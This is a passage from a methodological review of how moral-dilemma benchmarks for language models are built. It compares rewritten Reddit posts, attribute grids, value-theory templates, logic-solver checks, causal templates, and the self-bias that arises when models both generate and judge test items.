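*MoReBench* (2025) comes closest to comparing seeds. It tests how well models reason about moral problems, using 1,000 scenarios drawn from *DailyDilemmas*, AIRiskDilemmas and cases written by experts. The expert cases include examples from the ethics literature, debate cases from the Intercollegiate Ethics Bowl and case studies from a university ethics programme.

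The team also had a model write extended versions, 300 to 400 words long, of scenarios from the first two sources. They prompted it to keep the setting and the relationships but make the choice very hard by adding conflicting loyalties, professional or legal risks, effects on other people, time pressure and missing information. They used nearly the same prompt, without the length requirement, to turn the expert cases into dilemmas with two options. So a model rewrote even the benchmark items labeled "expert-written" before the tested models saw them.

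The published examples suggest that this prompt creates artifacts of its own. Two extended scenarios, one about a Himalayan expedition and one about a chess academy, both have a character called Maya and a deadline (a closing weather window and a championship in two weeks). In a scenario built from an expert case, a judge must sentence a fraudster to either 5 or 25 years, with nothing in between. The judge has also made a promise to the defendant's daughter, who is a former student, and holds sealed evidence that the defendant may attempt suicide. A judge would rarely face all of that at once. These are only a few examples, but every prompt included the same list of complications.

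#### How the scoring works

Because the dilemmas have no single right answer, *MoReBench* scores the reasoning instead of the choice. For each scenario, an expert in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed it. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria. Each criterion has a nonzero weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental).

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is in effect the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. A response meets a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. In the expedition case, reaching a clear conclusion about whether to climb on or turn back has a weight of 3, noting that turning back endangers the research grant has a weight of 2, and not recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind with Maya has a weight of 3. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether the response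 meets each criterion.

The team checked that the rubrics did not favour one choice over the other. Two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the average scores were almost the same.

#### What the scores can and can't show

The published results cover 500 of the scenarios and 14 reasoning models from 2025. The team scored both the final response and the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through the problem before it answers. These are the published averages:

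| Scenarios | Final responses | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday dilemmas (DailyDilemmas) | 71.8 | 53.5 |
| AI-risk dilemmas (AIRiskDilemmas) | 72.0 | 55.7 |
| Built from expert-written cases | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Original versions | 69.7 | 53.5 |
| Extended versions | 74.1 | 55.7 |

Models scored higher on the versions meant to be harder to decide. On final responses, all 14 models scored higher, by 2.0 to 7.3 points.

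Scores for the reasoning traces changed less uniformly. Ten models scored higher on the extended versions and GPT-5-nano-high scored the same, but GPT-5-high fell from 63.2 to 59.2, GPT-5-mini-high from 64.6 to 62.8 and GPT-oss-120b from 51.9 to 49.8. The GPT-5 traces are summaries, so a lower score may only mean that the summary left more out. The published trace averages differ slightly from the averages of the individual models' scores, which are 53.0 for the originals and 56.6 for the extended versions, but both are higher for the extended versions.

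Each scenario has its own rubric, and an expert who reads a longer and more complicated scenario writes different criteria, so 74 on one rubric and 70 on another are not on the same scale. The difference between these scores is not proof that the extension made the scenarios easier.

Longer scenarios also give a model more details to mention. The expedition rubric gives credit for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, recognising that Maya wants to continue and considering the grant. The scenario states or nearly states all of this, so a model can earn the points by going through the text. A much shorter scenario is about whether an AI with a slow robotic body should leave a rescue to faster humans. To meet one of its criteria, the model has to think of other physical factors itself, such as flexibility and grip strength, because the scenario never mentions them.

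A dilemma can also be easy to discuss even when it is hard to decide. If Emma's loyalty, her job and her honesty conflict, a model can name each of them and score well without being good at weighing them. For the same reasons, the higher scores can't show that the extension succeeded. A direct test would be to apply one rubric to both versions, or to ask people to choose and see whether they divide more evenly on the extended one, but the team reports neither.

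The comparison between sources has the same weakness. It is also uneven, because the averages for the first two sources mix original and extended versions, while all the expert cases went through the prompt that raises the tension. It is fairer to compare expert cases with extended versions, and their final-response scores are almost identical (73.9 and 74.1). There is no evidence in these results that starting from an expert's case made a scenario harder or easier for models.

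### Real posts with few or no edits

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides better evidence about rewriting. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and had Gemini 2.5 Flash make 11 edited versions of each. Three of the edits were trivial, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather. Two retold the post from another point of view, and six added a line meant to sway the reader. Four other models then judged who was at fault in the originals and the edited versions. The researchers excluded Gemini as a judge because a model may favour its own text.

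Two reviewers audited 100 of the edited posts. Both found the core conflict intact in every post, and 94% passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and naturalness. The failures were minor, such as a shift in tone or a detail that seemed out of place. In these reviewers' judgment, then, a model can make small changes to a real post without spoiling it.

The models' verdicts support this for the trivial edits but not for the retellings:

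| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial change | 7.5% |
| Line added to sway the reader | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |

Trivial changes altered verdicts no more often than the models' own inconsistency did. Depending on the model, 4% to 13% of verdicts varied when the model judged the same unedited post three times. The retellings changed far more verdicts, even though they were meant to keep all the facts. A pipeline that turns Emma's post into a story about "Emma, a bookkeeper" is also retelling it, so verdicts on the story may differ from verdicts on the post.

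Part of the effect may come from the judging instructions, which the researchers adapted to each format. Elsewhere in the study, moving identical instructions from the user's message to the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, changed 22.5% of verdicts. The researchers also didn't collect human verdicts on the edited posts. Readers might react to a retelling in the same way, which would mean the models are responding to something that matters to people too.

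Contested cases, where nobody is clearly at fault, seem to be the easiest to distort by rewriting. When a model's original verdict was that nobody was at fault, edits changed it 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the verdict was against the other person. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey, given that caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models judged nobody at fault, but three of the four judged him at fault after an edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

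The simplest option is to use the original posts unchanged, as Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did for their baseline. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) likewise has models judge forum posts using the forum's five labels, which include the poster being at fault and there being too little information.

A test built from a real post may still measure behavior that users seldom see, because people who bring a problem to a chatbot rarely ask it to choose one of five labels. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the dilemma alone, with no instructions, the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A second model translated these free-form answers into verdicts, which adds some error, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

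Even datasets of "real-world dilemmas" may contain processed versions of the original accounts. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks built from GPT-generated scenarios because they may miss how values conflict in real life. Their study instead uses 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, taken from a larger collection that Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) assembled from social media posts and surveys in *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*.

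The three models in the study received a description of each dilemma, not the raw post, and had to pick one of two options. This is closer to using a summarised case than a post as it stands. Emma's post would fit this format badly because her own idea of quietly handing the claim back is a third option.

All three models favoured options representing exploration and growth over those representing care and connection. Chen and colleagues did not test the same models on synthetic dilemmas, so it remains unknown whether real dilemmas lead to different conclusions.

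### What real posts bring with them

Forum posts also have artifacts, some of which come from the forum itself. On the unedited r/AmItheAsshole posts, 55.6% of the models' verdicts blamed only the other person, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva link to the forum's tendency to side with the poster. If the answer key also favors the poster, a model that always sides with the poster will score well without reading the posts. A test set therefore needs a better balance of verdicts than the forum supplies.

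The forum's users also shape the labels. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* cites research finding that male and older posters on Reddit were more likely to receive negative judgments. A dataset that uses the forum's verdicts as its reference may reward a model for sharing that tendency.

The choice of forum affects which conflicts appear. Chen and colleagues found that posts about careers often set security against growth, while posts about friendship set security against connection or respect. The women's forum had the widest mix of conflicts and supplied 54% of the dilemmas. The models chose security more often in dilemmas from that forum than in those from the careers forum. An overall score for a model's values therefore depends partly on how many posts came from each forum.

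Memorisation is harder to rule out. Forum posts are public, often with the community's verdict underneath, and older collections have spread them further. Scruples alone contains 32,000 dilemmas with 625,000 judgments. A model trained on a post may reproduce the verdict instead of judging the case. Expert cases carry the same risk if discussions of them have been published.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from January to March 2025 to reduce overlap with training data. That was reasonable for the models they tested, but newer models may well have been trained on those posts. Changing a name or the weather is unlikely to help much, since a model could still recognise the rest of the post. Memorised verdicts would also stay stable under trivial edits, so stability alone doesn't show that a model is judging the case.

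Heavier rewriting makes recognition less likely and also protects the people who wrote the posts. *DailyDilemmas* gives privacy as a reason to generate dilemmas, because Reddit users may not know how researchers will use their problems. Teams that keep the posts usually remove the usernames. SUITE, a benchmark described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replaces them with anonymous identifiers. Removing or replacing usernames offers limited protection if the dataset includes the text of the posts, because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence.

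The details that make a real case realistic can also identify the person who wrote it. Reducing Emma's account to a bookkeeper finding a false claim would protect her, but it would lose the facts that make her problem hard. Changing only names, dates and places would keep those facts, and the results for trivial changes suggest that most verdicts would stay the same. But a colleague who read about a firm of nine people, an unpaid van repair and a dinner on the night of a school concert would still know who wrote the account.

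## What does control by attributes, taxonomies and templates achieve?

Attribute control lets researchers decide in advance what each scenario should contain, such as its setting, relationships and conflicting values, and the generator writes a text to fit. Teams that start from real posts are instead limited to the mix of conflicts found on the forum. Researchers can specify the content with a grid of attributes, pairs of values taken from a theory, or a template that fixes how the harm comes about. This control improves coverage and balance, and added checks can remove some scenarios that contain no real conflict. There is much less evidence that it makes plots more varied, and it can make the text more formulaic.

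### Filling a grid

To build a grid, researchers list the possible values of each attribute and take every combination. If a team chooses 8 moral tensions, 6 relationships, 10 settings and 5 complications, the grid has 8 × 6 × 10 × 5 = 2,400 cells, and each cell becomes a prompt. One cell might combine honesty against loyalty, two friends, a small office and a deadline. With one scenario per cell, every tension appears 300 times and every setting 240 times, so no single subject can dominate.

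*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour, used a grid of 6 moral conflicts, 5 relationships, 5 domains and 5 complications. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one dilemma for each of the 750 cells. The study kept only the 196 dilemmas on which three models disagreed strongly, which left 554 cells empty, so balance has to be checked again after every filter. *GYROval* kept its grid nearly intact, with 225 items for 224 combinations of theme, modality and facet.

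Even a full grid guarantees only that every combination of labels has a scenario. These invented examples all fit their cells:

| Cell | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Honesty against loyalty, friend, small office, deadline | Emma, an accountant, finds that her friend Mark has falsified a claim due on Friday |
| Honesty against loyalty, sibling, hospital, missing information | Sarah, a nurse, finds that her brother has altered a patient's record, but does not know why |
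| Honesty against loyalty, mentor, university, irreversible outcome | Maya, a researcher, finds that her mentor has invented data for a paper that goes to print tonight |

All three have the same stock plot. If the generator uses that plot for every cell with this tension, the dataset will contain it 300 times and still have 100% coverage.

Varied facts do not guarantee varied text either. In *Synonymix* (2026), a model wrote life stories whose facts differed from person to person, yet several stories included a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor".

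Labels can also overlap, so two cells with different labels may produce much the same situation. In *Me, Myself, and π*, a child can count as either an intimate or a vulnerable relation, and the conflict between short-term and long-term interests resembles the complication in which acting now solves the immediate problem but sets a bad precedent. Other combinations are awkward, such as the 25 cells that pair a conflict between loyalty and truth with a stranger. A generator can fill these cells by making the main character loyal to somebody else, but the story may feel contrived.

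With many attributes, a full grid becomes impossible. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) uses up to about 50 attributes for each hospital discharge letter. Even with only two values per attribute, a grid of that size would have more than a quadrillion cells. The team sets how often each value should appear, then draws the values at random before a model writes the letter. This lets them deliberately include rare cases, and they say they aren't trying to match real-world frequencies. A team writing moral scenarios could do the same, but a model's average score on such a set would not describe its performance on the cases people usually bring.

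### What attributes change in the text

In an early test of attribute control, called AttrPrompt, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*) had ChatGPT write news, product reviews and forum posts for training topic classifiers. A simple prompt gave only the topic, while the attributed prompt added randomly chosen details. For news, these were a subtopic, length, writing style and location.

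Adding attributes to the prompts improved geographic balance. A classifier placed 68% of the news articles generated from simple prompts in North America and under 1% in Africa, while those generated with attributes were spread fairly evenly across continents. But the real *New York Times* articles also concentrated on North America, so the balanced set matched the newspaper's geography less closely.

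Texts on the same topic also became less alike, though they stayed more alike than human-written ones. The team measured this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Lower similarity means more variety:

| Texts on the same topic | Simple prompt | With attributes | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.568 | 0.474 | 0.358 |
| Product reviews | 0.620 | 0.483 | 0.251 |
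| Reddit posts | 0.818 | 0.474 | 0.261 |
| StackExchange posts | 0.804 | 0.375 | 0.196 |

Vocabulary improved far less. In the news set it grew from 20,600 to 21,400 words, compared with 70,800 in the real articles. The similarity between news articles on *different* topics rose from 0.101 to 0.159, possibly because they now shared the same few locations and styles.

A later test suggests that adding detail to a persona prompt soon stops reducing repetition. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts in the role of 100 different people. Some prompts described the person in detail, while others gave only the first clause of the description, such as "a PR manager". They measured repetition by how much software could compress the answers, because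 repetitive text compresses more. For Llama 3.3 70B, the compression ratio was 2.71 with either description and 2.77 with none. For DeepSeek-V3, it was 2.27 with the detailed description, 2.30 with the short one and 2.36 with none.

Asking for answers about as long as the human ones, without a persona, lowered the ratio to 2.57 and 2.29. Length itself affects such measures, so it may explain part of the drop. According to *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), prompt length can also distort tests of personas. A fair test of a grid would therefore compare prompts of similar length and hold scenario length constant.

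*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of rules of conduct sorted by Chinese core values, provides the closest test on moral material. For each of 12 values, a model wrote scenarios either from the value's name alone or from the name plus one of five concrete rules. Adding the rules raised the average distance between scenarios for the same value from 0.71 to 0.78. Nearly all of this gain came from four values, led by the rule of law, and the other eight gained about 0.01 on average. Any five different prompts would probably produce more variety than one prompt used repeatedly, so the result gives modest support for concrete rules in particular.

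### Pairs of values from a theory

Several teams take their grid's list of tensions from a theory. *Right vs. Right* uses four conflicts described by the ethics writer Rushworth Kidder: truth against loyalty, individual against community, short term against long term, and justice against mercy. The list of 23 domains where dilemmas occur came from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet then each wrote ten scenarios for every combination of conflict and domain, for a total of 1,840.

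The team kept 1,730 of these drafts, or 94%. A draft passed if it had the right format and if the generator's accompanying explanation mentioned both values. Neither check tests whether the scenario itself contains a good dilemma. The team prompted the generators not to name the values or explain the conflict, but in the published example a woman is "torn between telling her sister-in-law the truth and protecting her brother", who is having an affair. The domains also overlap, since workplace, business and corporate are separate entries, as are legal, law enforcement and criminal justice.

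Models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time on the items they answered consistently. They may well prefer truth, but the loyal option may also have been worse in many scenarios. In the published example, being loyal means helping to hide an affair. Human judgments on the same items would help separate these explanations.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) derives its conflicts from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges ten values in a circle, where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Power and achievement lie opposite universalism (concern for all people and nature) and benevolence (care for those close to you), which gives four pairs. Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, which gives nine more. The paper excludes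 hedonism against security because hedonism mainly conflicts with conformity and tradition, leaving 12 pairs.

The researchers designed three story templates for each pair, one public, one professional and one personal. In one of the 36 templates, a country plans a project that will give it power over its region but harm the countries downstream. This template has three options each for the project, the benefit and the harm, which makes 27 possible combinations. GPT-4o turned such combinations into full scenarios. The final set has 1,440 questions, including versions that add time pressure or ask the model to take a side.

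Zhang and colleagues' 1,440 questions come from 36 basic stories. They checked whether questions from the same template were sufficiently diverse, and found an average similarity of only 0.188. But their measure compares the words in two texts, and such measures can't capture repeated plots, as *Echoes in AI* (2025) argues about generated stories. A dam that causes a drought and a canal that destroys a wetland would count as varied, even though the plots are similar.

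A choice can be easy even when the theory treats the two values as opposed. In the template that sets achievement against benevolence, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse, in one version from a heart attack. The values conflict, but few people would defend continuing to run.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) guards against this more directly. It uses a finer version of Schwartz's theory, with 19 values, and draws 132 pairs from different regions of the circle. For each pair, a model wrote about a dozen first-person scenarios ending in an open request for advice, along with a short response for each side. The instructions required both responses to be comparably defensible. Three model judges then checked each scenario for a defensible conflict and rhetorical balance. The final set has 1,501 scenarios.

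These checks address lopsided options, but wording that sways people and not models could still pass. The judges also labelled every value that each response expressed, because a story written around two values often involves others. To see whether such conflicts occur in practice, the researchers sampled 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and found a value tension in a quarter of the requests for personal advice. This supports testing models on value conflicts, but it doesn't show that the generated scenarios resemble the real requests.

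### Testing whether the duties really conflict

A scenario can be assigned two opposing values and still have an easy way out. For *RoleCDE* (2026), a benchmark for models that play characters, people remove conflicts that are ambiguous or easy to reconcile. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, automate this check with a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. They were training a small model to argue about moral dilemmas and wanted to exclude cases that a trivial compromise would settle.

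A language model first translates each dilemma into a premise, which states the facts, and two duties. The dilemma passes if the solver confirms three things:

1. The premise and the first duty can both hold.
2. The premise and the second duty can both hold.
3. The premise and both duties can't all hold together.

Suppose Emma, in the Emma scenario, has a duty not to approve a false claim and a duty not to report Mark. She can fulfil both by handing the claim back to him, so the solver would reject the dilemma. It would accept the dilemma if her duties were to tell the manager and not to tell the manager.

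In a first batch of 130 machine-written dilemmas, 101 (77.7%) passed. In 20 others (15.4%), both duties could be met, so these were not real conflicts as encoded. The remaining nine (6.9%) had faulty encodings, mostly because the premise already ruled out one of the duties. Of 185 dilemmas that a model extracted from four classic novels, 156 (84.3%) passed. The difference between the two pass rates is small enough to be due to chance.

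The solver checks only the model's translation, not the story itself, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge. Even the worked example in their prompt is mistranslated. It concerns a man who steals bread for a starving child, but the premise states that he has stolen the bread, which makes the duty not to steal impossible to fulfil. The example would therefore fail the check. Of the 20 machine-written dilemmas whose duties were compatible, seven had an empty premise, so the fault in those seven may lie in the translation.

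Bad dilemmas can also pass the check. The prompt for the novels suggests encoding conflicting duties as a statement and its negation, and a model could describe almost any choice that way. The encoding also can't express that one duty outweighs the other, so the original Emma scenario would pass with its loaded wording intact. Even a perfect check would remove some realistic cases, because many real problems allow a compromise, and Choi and colleagues found that people often choose one when they can. The check is therefore better suited to tests that need a forced choice between two options than to tests of practical advice.

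The team also compared the variety of the machine-written and literary dilemmas using the Vendi score, which roughly counts the distinct items in a set. They calculated it with three embedding models on samples of 25 dilemmas, and the machine-written set scored higher each time (6.48 against 4.39, 7.96 against 6.97, and 3.78 against 3.27). A second measure, effective rank, was slightly higher for the dilemmas from novels, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

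This is encouraging, but the novels are an easy standard to match. Nearly half of the literary dilemmas come from *Les Misérables*, so many share a setting and characters. A model had also summarised all of them, which probably removed much of what distinguishes Hugo from Austen. The comparison provides little evidence about whether machine-written plots are as varied as the situations in people's lives.

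### Causal templates and OffTheRails

A template can also control how the harm in a scenario comes about. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used a template to vary three factors in a benchmark called OffTheRails. Earlier psychological research had linked all three to moral judgment: whether the harm is a means to a good outcome or a side effect, whether it is avoidable, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it.

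The team represents each scenario as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If the harm is a means, the arrows run from the action to the harm and from the harm to the good outcome. If the harm is a side effect, separate arrows run from the action to the harm and to the good outcome. An unavoidable harm also has an external cause, so it happens whatever the agent does. In the omission versions, someone else's action causes the harm, and the agent could stop it but doesn't.

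GPT-4 filled in the graph in two stages. It first wrote the core of the story, including the agent, the action, the good outcome and the harm. It wrote the means version and the side-effect version in response to separate requests, because it often mixed them up when it wrote both at once. In the second stage it added the material for avoidability and for act or omission, and a program combined the pieces. People had to supervise only the first stage. Each scenario has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, so 50 scenarios give 400 items.

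One scenario is about Noor, an architect. In the versions where the harm is a means, renovating a city park requires closing it for a while, which disappoints residents:

| Version | What happens |
|---|---|
| Avoidable, act | The park would stay open without the renovation. Noor renovates it. |
| Unavoidable, act | The park would close anyway because of a city construction order. Noor renovates it. |
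| Avoidable, omission | Noor's colleague can renovate the park. Noor could keep it open by stopping her colleague, but does not. |
| Unavoidable, omission | Noor does not stop her colleague, and the park would have closed anyway. |

#### What the two studies found

The researchers tested 10 of the 50 scenarios on people. In the first study, 80 participants used a seven-point scale to rate how good or bad the outcomes were. Severe harms scored 1.42 points worse than mild ones, and very good outcomes scored 0.69 points better than mildly good ones. The second study used only the mild versions, because severe harm can overshadow the other factors.

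In that second study, 100 participants each judged 16 items, which gave 20 ratings for each of the 80 items. They rated whether the agent's behaviour was morally permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. The table shows the differences in their ratings, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

| Comparison | Permissible | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
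| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Act minus omission | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | +0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

As the team predicted, people judged harm less permissible and more intentional when it was avoidable or a means to an end, but the effects were weak. The team reports no credible effect of act versus omission. However, the interval for permissibility excludes zero, and people rated acts slightly more permissible than omissions, the opposite of the expected direction. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed much the same overall pattern as people.

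Fränken and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak effects. Their scenarios are more varied than the usual trolley problems (in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer), which leaves more room for uncertainty. The omission versions add a second person, and failing to stop a colleague may feel different from failing to stop a trolley. Readers may also assume that someone else would renovate the park if Noor refused, which would make the "avoidable" harm seem unavoidable.

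The Noor scenario suggests another possible reason. The loss of the park is described as a means, but the residents' disappointment doesn't improve any facilities and looks more like a side effect of the building work. If other scenarios have the same flaw, people were comparing two versions of a side effect, so we would expect a small difference. The template guarantees that the words "as a means to" appear, but someone still has to check that the story fits them. GPT-4's confusion of the two structures made such errors more likely, and newer generators may make fewer of them.

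#### Formulaic text in matched versions

The stitched text is also stiff. Each published item opens with a statement that Noor faces a moral dilemma, then describes what would happen if she acted otherwise. Kilov and colleagues list such statements among the signals of what is morally relevant. People with real problems also seldom know so exactly what would happen if they acted otherwise.

This matters less when researchers compare versions of the same scenario. If the announcement makes a model more cautious, it should do so in all eight versions, so the difference between avoidable and unavoidable harm can still be informative. Averaging the answers to measure how permissive a model is carries more risk, because the wording may shift the whole result. The 400 items also come from only 50 scenarios, so a model that misreads the park story may get all eight versions wrong.

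## Do several generator models do better than one?

A grid of attributes varies what a generator writes about, but one model still writes every scenario. Using several models could reduce self-bias, the advantage a model gains when it is tested on items it wrote itself, and could widen the range of scenarios if the models write differently. There is fairly good evidence that it reduces self-bias, though this comes from tasks such as mathematics. The evidence for a wider range is weak, because models from different companies often write alike.

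### Measuring self-bias

A high score on a model's own test doesn't prove self-bias, since the model may simply have written easy questions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore use a relative score, which is a model's accuracy divided by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test. They define self-bias as:

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

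Suppose a model scores 75% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, so its relative score is 1.25. On a human-written test, it scores 69% and the reference models average 60%, so its relative score is 1.15. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10, which equals 6 percentage points when the average is 60%.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a maths test and a general-knowledge test, and all seven took every test. The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in general knowledge. Some models scored relatively badly on all the machine-written tests. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to those models having seen the human-written questions in training (contamination), which inflated the baseline.

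The team then looked for causes by changing one part of a test at a time:

| Possible cause | How the team isolated it | Maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Human-written questions, with the model's answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Favoured topics | The model's questions, which o3-mini reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style | Human-written questions and key, with the model rewording the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

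Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the three effects combined in maths and 80% in general knowledge. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the mistake is then marked correct.

Many moral items have no answer key, so the largest source of self-bias may be absent. If the generator writes the key, however, the problem could be worse than in maths. Another model can check a sum, but a key stating that Emma should give Mark a day to withdraw his claim is just the generator's output on a matter of opinion, and the same model will probably produce the same answer when it is tested. Using labels from people instead of the generator's key would avoid this.

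### What pooling removes

Yuan and colleagues fix each cause separately before they combine the tests. Every generator receives the others' topic lists and merges them into one. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question. The generator that wrote the question then compares its answer key with the other generators' answers and reasoning, and corrects the key if necessary.

The simplest way to combine the tests is to take an equal share from each. The team also tried weighted shares, starting with equal weights and calculating every model's score on the pooled tests. They then gave a generator's test more weight if the models' scores on it closely followed their scores on the pooled tests, and repeated the process until the weights settled.

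The table shows average self-bias and, in brackets, the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests. Test size is constant throughout.

| Method | Maths | General knowledge | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 (0.79) | 0.080 (0.68) | 0.110 (0.65) |
| One generator, with the three fixes | 0.100 (0.84) | 0.052 (0.71) | 0.093 (0.66) |
| Fixes and equal shares | 0.022 (0.92) | 0.008 (0.80) | 0.018 (0.78) |
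| Fixes and weighted shares | 0.014 (0.94) | 0.001 (0.83) | 0.005 (0.81) |

Pooling reduced self-bias far more than the fixes did and made the scores agree better with scores on human-written tests. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens.

With equal shares, using more generators reduced self-bias from 0.031 with three to 0.008 with seven. Weighting made almost no difference with three generators (0.030), probably because the right weights are hard to estimate from so few tests.

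For moral scenarios, weighting also carries a risk because it favours generators whose tests agree with the rest of the pool. If most generators write the same stock plot, one that doesn't may produce different scores and therefore get a smaller share.

### When a model also judges the answers

Researchers often use a judge model to score free-form answers to moral questions. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation, which also has no single correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text judged the translations of it.

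Although the prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, each model came first in its own ranking. On average, Gemini ranked itself 0.26 places higher than the other two models ranked it, GPT-4.1 0.29 and Claude 0.55. When an independent quality measure replaced the judges, these advantages shrank to 0.12, 0.24 and 0.09. Writing the texts appears to give a model some advantage, and judging the answers adds to it.

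Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even across topics. To see whether this similarity affected self-bias, Xu and colleagues used the independent measure to compare the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with the 50 least varied. Self-bias was lower with the most varied texts, falling from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini, from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.21 to slightly below zero for Claude. Compared with a random 50, the most varied texts reduced self-bias by only 0.04 places for Gemini and GPT-4.1 and 0.10 for Claude. Choosing varied texts therefore reduces self-bias, but it means discarding three quarters of the drafts.

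Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English, which they handle better. In a second task with open-ended English chat prompts, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, though GPT-4.1 still ranked itself 0.21 places higher than the others ranked it. Self-bias may therefore be less of a problem for researchers generating moral scenarios in English than for those working in a language the generator handles poorly.

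Xu and colleagues suggest having a different model paraphrase each text, but they did not test this. Yuan and colleagues tested nearly the same step on its own, and it reduced self-bias only slightly in maths, from 0.121 to 0.107, and not at all in commonsense reasoning.

### Who is still at a disadvantage?

Pooling items from several generators spreads self-bias among them instead of removing it. Suppose four models each write a quarter of the test, and each gains 6 points on its own items. Each then gains 1.5 points on the whole test. These gains cancel when the four are compared with one another, but a tested model that wrote no items is at a 1.5-point disadvantage.

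In this invented example, models A to D are equally good and E is slightly better:

| Model | True score | A writes every item | A, B, C and D write a quarter each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 66 | 61.5 |
| B, C and D | 60 | 60 | 61.5 |
| E | 61 | 61 | 61 |

E should rank first, but it ranks second with one generator and last with four, even though the error in any one score is much smaller with four. This matters most for models of similar ability, where 1.5 points can change the order.

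One solution is to leave out each model's own items when calculating its score. This works if all the generators write equally difficult items. But suppose every model scores 60% on the items by A, B and C and 52% on those by D. D's score is 60% because it leaves out D's harder items, while A's score includes them and is 57.3%. A fairer method is to compare two models only on items that neither of them wrote.

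*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, found that models scored on average only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family (models by the same developer) than on other tasks. That average hides large differences between models. GLM-5.1 scored 25.5 points higher on its own family's tasks, while MiniMax-M3 scored 19.0 points lower. Excluding its own family's tasks lowered GLM-5.1's overall score from 50.3, clearly ahead of the third-placed model, to 46.4, level with that model. These gaps are differences in raw scores, so they may partly reflect how hard each family's tasks were.

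Zheng and colleagues also found that family effects were usually modest on average, with exceptions in both directions. They recommend publishing a table of results for every pairing of generator and tested model, so readers can find the exceptions. In *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand the rules for software versions, no model had a significant advantage on its own items, and Gemini scored 14 points lower on its own items than on other models' items. An independent program supplied the answer key, so models could not gain points by repeating their own errors.

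A single generator may be enough if a team leaves it out of the ranking, ideally along with closely related models. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations, repeated the generation step with Claude Opus 4.7 in place of GPT-5.5. It found that the bias affected whichever model had written the conversations, while the ranks of the other models barely changed.

### Mixed generators in moral datasets

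At least two datasets of moral or value conflicts use several generators. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* drew 600 dilemmas from o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet "to avoid the bias" and selected 60 for debates between models. Its description of the dataset doesn't give each generator's share or compare the generators, and the paper groups its main results by tested model. The study therefore provides no evidence that mixing generators worked.

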